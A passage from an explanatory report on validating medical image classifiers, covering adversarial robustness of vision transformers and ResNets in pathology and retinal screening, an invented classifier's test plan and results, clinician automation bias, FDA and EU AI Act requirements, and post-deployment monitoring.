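In an earlier study, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) found vision transformers more stable than convolutional networks. They trained both kinds of network to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, tested them on 249 patients from another hospital, and then searched for changes that would alter the diagnosis. With ε = 0.0015, the AUC of a ResNet fell from 0.960 to 0.429, while the vision transformer's fell only from 0.958 to 0.827.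 On a harder task with stomach cancer, the same search reduced the ResNet's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000, meaning it ranked every pair of patients in the wrong order.

Before the change, the transformer's representation also separated the cancer types more clearly than the ResNet's did, and the change disturbed its clusters less. A larger convolutional network with more pretraining was no more stable than the ResNet, so the transformer's advantage probably doesn't come from size or pretraining alone.

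These results seem to contradict Shams and colleagues, but the studies allowed changes of very different sizes. If both used pixel values between 0 and 1, the smallest limit in the PRM experiments, 0.02, is 13 times the 0.0015 that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe as high. They also ran a test on 450 tiles with a limit of 0.1, and there the transformer's advantage nearly disappeared:

| Limit ε | ResNet: share of attacks that succeeded | Vision transformer: share of attacks that succeeded |
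|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 60.9% |

Most likely, vision transformers resist very small changes better than convolutional networks do, but both fail when the search allows larger changes. These can still be hard to see. In a blinded test, observers began to notice the changes at a limit of about 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for the ResNet. Those figures apply to stained tissue, which has a lot of fine texture. The same change might be easier to see on the smooth background of a retinal photograph.

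Medical images may also be easier to attack than everyday photographs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) cites reviews that attribute this to medical images being standardised, with very similar backgrounds. In Shams and colleagues' data, even retinal photographs with different diagnoses had a structural similarity of about 0.75, so the search may have started closer to its target than it would with photographs of a dog and a church.

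Worst-case stability matters most to a hospital if someone has access to the images and could gain from a false diagnosis. Ordinary stability matters for every patient, but PRM doesn't measure it. The natural changes from the previous section, including repeat scans of the same slide, test it better.

### Adversarial training

The best-studied defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer first searches for the allowed change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image:

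minimise the average of [max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, even those that help on ordinary images, so it can lower accuracy somewhat. When they repeated their matching experiment with an adversarially trained network, the altered images looked more like the images they were supposed to match. Networks trained on these altered images without adversarial training were also more robust.

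Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues applied adversarial training with ε = 0.0015 to both of their kidney cancer classifiers. The table gives the AUC.

| Limit ε in the test | ResNet | ResNet, adversarial training | Vision transformer | Vision transformer, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
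| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.906 |

The training reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly and removed most of the damage. At the highest limit, the trained ResNet did better than the trained transformer, so the training method mattered more here than the network's design.

The protection did not extend far beyond the changes used in training. At a limit of 0.1, attacks on the trained transformer succeeded for 60.7% of tiles, compared with 60.9% before. For the ResNet, the rate rose from 64.0% to 72.4%. Training also gave little protection against AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail instead of adding noise. At its highest setting, AdvDrop succeeded on 64.4% of tiles with the trained transformer and 45.1% with the ordinary one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore warn that developers need to know precisely what kind of attack to expect.

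Shams and colleagues doubt that conventional robustness training can solve the problem. They cite a study by Mao and colleagues in which adjusting only the final linear layer didn't help. That is to be expected, since adjusting that layer doesn't change the representation. The result isn't evidence against adversarial training of the whole network, which Shams and colleagues did not try. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could train on images with the disruptive pattern, but they did not test this in their preprint.

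To protect the representation itself, a developer could search for the tiny change to the image that moves it furthest and train the network to reduce that movement. The training would also have to preserve the differences between patients, for the same reason it had to when researchers trained CLIP to ignore compression.

### Checking images with noise

Shams and colleagues propose detecting matched images instead of making the network more stable. They noticed that noise affects the classification of matched images much more than it affects the classification of ordinary ones. Their check adds random noise to an incoming image, classifies both versions, and flags the image if the labels differ. The method takes little computation and doesn't require retraining. Islam and colleagues had used a similar check to protect a robot's navigation system.

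The researchers describe the check as reliable over a broad range of noise levels, but they don't report what share of altered images it detects or how often it flags unaltered ones. Without both figures, a hospital can't judge whether the check is useful. False alarms could far outnumber real detections, as in screening for a rare disease. If 10 of 10,000 photographs are altered, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms.

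The false alarms would probably be more common for some patients than for others. If an eye is on the border between mild and moderate disease, a little noise can change its predicted grade even if nobody has tampered with the photograph. A test of the method should therefore use several strengths of noise and report false alarms separately for each grade and for poor-quality images.

A test of the check should also include attackers who know about it. They could look for a change that keeps its effect when noise is added, though that change might be more visible. Detectors commonly have this weakness. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

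Keeping a network's weights secret makes PRM harder, because the search needs them to compute the gradient. But many medical classifiers use a public foundation model, and changes computed for one network can affect another. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, other networks misclassified an average of 54% of the altered images, though usually not as the target class. Wang and colleagues' pattern also worked on pathology models it was not made for. A developer who relies on secret weights should therefore test the classifier with images altered for similar public models.

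## Deciding whether a classifier is fit for diagnosis

A classifier rarely passes every test, and some failures matter far more than others. Averaging the results would hide the serious failures, because a good heat map doesn't make up for a missed disease. Whether a failure is acceptable depends on who will use the classifier, for which patients, and what happens when it is wrong. A classifier that only sorts a specialist's reading list can safely make more mistakes than one used to decide whether patients go home.

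### The intended use and the harm of each error

Suppose a developer wants to sell a vision transformer to primary care clinics. A nurse photographs the eyes of patients with diabetes, and the classifier's output determines who is referred to an eye specialist. Everyone with moderate or worse retinopathy should be referred. Nobody checks the photographs of patients who aren't referred. This classifier and all its results are invented.

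Of every 1,000 patients, 100 need a referral. The clinics' doctors and patients agree that missing one of them does as much harm as 20 unnecessary referrals. At present, specialists read all the photographs. They find 85% of the patients who need a referral and wrongly refer 10% of the others, so the harm per 1,000 patients is

15 × 20 + 90 = 390

A classifier with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 83% would do about the same harm (12 × 20 + 153 = 393). The developer uses these two figures as pass marks.

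The weights also determine the best decision threshold. If a patient has probability p of needing a referral, not referring causes an expected harm of 20p, and referring causes 1 − p. The classifier should therefore refer everyone with p above 1/21, or about 4.8%. This threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so the developer has to check them as well as the AUC.

The factor of 20 is a value judgement, and testing the network cannot determine it. With a factor of 5, the specialists' harm would be 165 and the classifier's 213, so the classifier would be clearly worse than current practice.

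### Pass marks and consequences

The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed test was unimportant. Chance is another reason. If a sound classifier has a 5% probability of failing each of twelve independent tests, it will fail at least one of them 46% of the time. The plan should therefore also specify what follows from each failure:

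- A failure stops deployment if it shows that ordinary patients within the intended use would be worse off, or if it makes the other results unreliable. Finding the same patients in the training and test sets is an example of the latter.
- A failure narrows the permitted use if it affects a group that the clinic can recognise in advance, such as photographs from one camera.
- A failure calls for monitoring if it reveals a weakness that does no measurable harm now but could do so when conditions change.

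Some tests produce no failures at all, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier has no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 cases without a failure, and one failure in 300 would raise it to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%. The cases have to be independent, so two eyes of the same patient don't count as two cases.

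### The invented classifier's results

The developer trained the classifier on photographs from two makes of desktop camera. The main test uses photographs of 4,000 patients from clinics that supplied no training data, and three specialists graded every photograph. A smaller set of photographs comes from handheld cameras. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
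|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, desktop cameras | Lower limit at least 88% | 368 of 400, 92.0% (89.3–94.7%) | Pass |
| Specificity, desktop cameras | Lower limit at least 83% | 3,096 of 3,600, 86.0% (84.9–87.1%) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, handheld cameras | Lower limit at least 88% | 41 of 60, 68.3% (56.6–80.1%) | Fail |
| Missed proliferative disease | Upper bound at most 5% | 0 of 40, upper bound 7.5% | Undecided |
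| Baseline network given only the border of the photograph | AUC at most 0.60 | 0.56 | Pass |
| Linear probe for haemorrhages | AUC at least 0.85, and 0.10 above an untrained copy | 0.93, untrained 0.68 | Pass |
| Neighbours by disease or camera (PathoROB's index) | At least 0.50, the chance value | 0.31 | Fail |
| Switching off the camera features found by a sparse autoencoder | At most 2% of decisions change | 0.8% | Pass |
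| Pointing game for relevance maps | At least 0.70 | 0.52 | Fail |
| Editing out the lesions | Score falls at least 5 times as far as after a sham edit | 2.8 against 0.2 | Pass |
| Repeat photographs of the same eye | Same decision for at least 93% | 192 of 200, 96% | Pass |
| Projected representation matching, ε = 0.02 | At most 10% of decisions change | 188 of 200, 94% | Fail |

With desktop cameras, the harm per 1,000 patients is 8 × 20 + 126 = 286, which is below the specialists' 390. With handheld cameras, it would be about 760 if the specificity stayed the same. The developer therefore excludes handheld cameras, and the software rejects their photographs. A district where nobody screens these patients might reasonably allow them, since the harm there is 100 × 20 = 2,000. Its doctors would have to make sure that patients didn't treat a negative result as reliable.

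The test for proliferative disease, the most dangerous grade, had too few patients, so the developer decides in advance to collect exactly 25 more. None are missed, which lowers the upper bound on the miss rate to 3/65 = 4.6%. Adding patients one at a time and stopping as soon as the result looked good would have made the bound too optimistic.

The neighbour test shows that the representation groups photographs by camera, but the classifier still does well at new clinics, and switching off the camera features changes few decisions. This could be because the head makes little use of camera information for the two familiar makes. Nobody knows where photographs from a third make would fall in the representation, and the handheld results suggest that the classifier may do worse on unfamiliar cameras. Blur could also explain those results, which the developer can check by photographing the same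 eyes with both kinds of camera. In the meantime, the permitted use covers only the two makes tested, and every new model of camera needs its own test.

The relevance maps miss the lesions in almost half the photographs, but editing out the lesions lowers the score sharply. The edit deserves more weight here because it tests the output directly, while the maps may contain artefacts. The maps' failure doesn't stop deployment, but the developer removes the maps from the clinics' screens.

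Projected representation matching changes the diagnosis in nearly every photograph, but retaking the photograph hardly ever does. This weakness therefore affects ordinary patients only if someone tampers with an image. The clinics send photographs straight from the camera over an authenticated connection, and the software accepts no uploaded files. The same result should stop deployment if an insurer wanted to pay claims automatically based on photographs uploaded by claimants.

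If sensitivity at the new clinics had been 70%, no probe or heat map result could have justified using the classifier. The decision is harder when a classifier has excellent accuracy but its score doesn't change after an editor removes every visible lesion. It might be using an early sign of disease that doctors don't know about, or some trace of the clinic where the image was taken. The developer should stop until further tests distinguish between these explanations, though not everyone agrees that such a classifier needs explaining.

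### Whether anyone needs to understand the classifier

Some philosophers and doctors think that AI, like drugs, should be judged by whether it helps patients. If a prospective trial, which follows patients from the time of the test, shows that patients do better with a classifier, then in their view it doesn't matter how the classifier reaches its predictions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. On this view, choosing a less accurate classifier because people can understand it means accepting missed diagnoses that could have been avoided.

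Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explainable AI methods can't reliably explain individual decisions and recommend rigorous validation instead. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call what a clinician gains from an explanation added afterwards "ersatz understanding", meaning that the clinician feels better informed but knows little more about how the model works.

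The opposing side points out that a trial tests one version of a classifier on particular equipment. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but clinics replace their cameras and developers update their models. Trials also need many patients to include enough cases from rare groups. If 1 in 100 patients has proliferative disease, collecting 300 cases takes 30,000 patients. Doing this separately for five cameras would take 150,000, and a new version of the model would require another 150,000.

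Both sides cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care lowered their death rate. Caruana and colleagues preferred a transparent model in which they could see and correct the error. Defenders of outcome testing reply that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care. It would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needs that care, which is a different task and requires a different test.

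This reply is sound, but it depends on someone noticing that the task has changed. A hospital that knew only the network's accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Tests of the representation can provide that reason. In the invented example, the neighbour test shows that a new camera is a risk before the clinic photographs any patients with it. The test doesn't show how much accuracy will fall, so the clinic still needs an outcome test with that camera.

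The two sides are also partly discussing different things, because the criticism of explanations applies mainly to those that clinicians receive for individual patients. A developer who edits lesions out of 1,000 photographs is running an experiment on the classifier, and the result doesn't have to be intuitive. The case for such experiments is therefore much stronger than that for showing heat maps to clinicians.

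### What clinical trials have found

The best trial evidence for imaging AI comes from breast screening. MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a procedure in which an AI system scored each mammogram. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the system's marks available. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). This result matters because a higher detection rate alone could reflect extra harmless tumours. The trial did not show whether fewer women died.

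Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that makes its decision without a doctor, on 900 patients in American primary care clinics. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. The trial was prospective, but it measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight.

Both systems are built on convolutional networks. IDx-DR also uses separate detectors for different kinds of lesion, so its design is somewhat like a concept bottleneck. Neither trial is direct evidence about a vision transformer that produces one representation for the whole photograph. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter should be especially reluctant to extend these results to a new architecture, because doing so relies on a belief about how the two kinds of network work.

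### Clinicians who follow wrong predictions

In many hospitals, a doctor makes the final diagnosis after looking at the classifier's output. This protects patients from the classifier's mistakes only if the doctor notices them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

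| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap in accuracy is too wide for difficult mammograms to be the main reason, though some may have been difficult anyway.

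*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help doctors recognise a bad prediction. In the experiment, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. A model with ordinary performance raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. This 2.2-point difference was too small to show that the maps gave any protection.

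These experiments used selected cases, and doctors may be more careful with real patients or less careful when busy. The results still show that adding a doctor doesn't automatically make a faulty classifier safe. A developer should test doctors and the classifier together, include cases the classifier gets wrong, and compare the results with and without heat maps. Doctors are better off without heat maps that raise their confidence but not their accuracy.

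A diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it sensibly and the patient accepts the treatment. An interpretable classifier could therefore produce better outcomes than a slightly more accurate one if it helped doctors understand when to distrust it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and trials of doctors using each kind of classifier could test it. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that ordinary heat maps don't give doctors this understanding.

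### What regulators ask for

#### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The guidance covers the whole life of a device and emphasises bias and clear labelling of the device's limitations. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices* lists what a developer should submit, including a description of the device, validation of its performance and a plan for managing risks. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA increasingly expects developers to describe the model's architecture, validate it on representative populations and monitor it for drift, a gradual change in performance. The guidance was still a draft at the beginning of October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is one of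 the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), concerns plans in which a developer describes changes to a model in advance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan also sets out how the developer will assess the changes, and FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable. The plan is an obvious place for developers to commit to repeating representation tests after an update.

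In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI. The paper doesn't cover an ordinary classifier that only assigns a grade, but it would probably cover a model that writes a report on the photograph. It sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. Possible clinical evidence ranges from old patient data to prospective studies, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Shadow deployment, in which the model processes real patients' data without affecting their care, falls between the two.

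#### European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, or a safety component of such a device. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most diagnostic imaging software meets this condition. Industry associations wanted developers to follow only the medical device rules, but legislators kept both sets.

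The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of these duties it will limit because device law already provides equivalent protection. A classifier on the market before the 2028 date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the foundation model inside a classifier would probably count as a significant change.

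Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The developer must state its accuracy in the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people. The instructions for the invented classifier would have to mention its failure with handheld cameras.

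Two other duties relate more closely to the network's internal workings. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system's operation to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Article 15, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". A developer could use projected representation matching to show how vulnerable a classifier is, though the law doesn't prescribe a particular test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

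The Omnibus also makes some subgroup tests easier. Developers may process sensitive personal data, including ethnicity, if they follow strict safeguards and the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups.

Developers can meet all of these American and European duties and recommendations with good evidence of performance. They don't need evidence about representations, so a neighbour test or a probe is optional. This may change. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. It would also let manufacturers rely more on non-clinical evidence, such as computer-based studies, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. Representation tests might qualify as such evidence, but they shouldn't replace tests on patients.

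### Monitoring after deployment

The simplest thing to monitor is how many patients the classifier refers. In every 1,000 patients, 100 need referral. The invented classifier should refer 92 of them and 126 of the other 900, for a total of 218. If a clinic network screens 1,000 patients a month, the monthly total will usually fall between 179 and 257, three standard deviations either side of 218. If a software update in the cameras raises false referrals from 14% to 20%, the total rises to 272, which is above that range, and the clinics notice within a month.

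A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect this way. If it drops from 92% to 80%, the classifier refers 206 patients a month instead of 218, which is well within the normal range, while 12 more patients a month go home with untreated disease. To detect this, specialists have to check some of the patients the classifier did not refer. About 1.0% of those patients have missed disease at a sensitivity of 92%, and about 2.5% do at 80%. Checking 100 of them a month would find about 1 case at 92% and 2 or 3 at 80%, which is too few to tell the difference. Over a year, the totals would be about 12 and 30, which is a clear difference, but by then many patients would have had a wrong result.

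The representation can provide an earlier warning because it is available immediately, without a diagnosis. The clinics compute the average representation of each month's photographs and compare it with the average from the original test. A new camera or a dirty lens may shift the average within days. The shift could be harmless, so the right response is to have specialists check more patients at the affected clinic. The comparison also misses changes that don't affect the representation, such as a new definition of which patients need a referral.

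Updates need a different check. Before releasing each new version, the developer runs it on a fixed set of photographs with known diagnoses, including repeat and edited photographs. Scores for individual patients matter as well as the total. Suppose an update corrects 30 old mistakes and introduces 25 new ones. Accuracy rises slightly, but if 20 of the new mistakes are in patients over 80, the developer should not release the update. Because developers choose versions that do well on the fixed set, its scores eventually overstate how well the classifier does on new photographs, so each check has to include some new ones.

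The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A useful plan specifies who can switch the classifier off and when. The hypothetical clinics agree to send every photograph back to the specialists if referrals fall outside the expected range for two months in a row, or if the classifier misses a single case of proliferative disease, until someone finds the cause.
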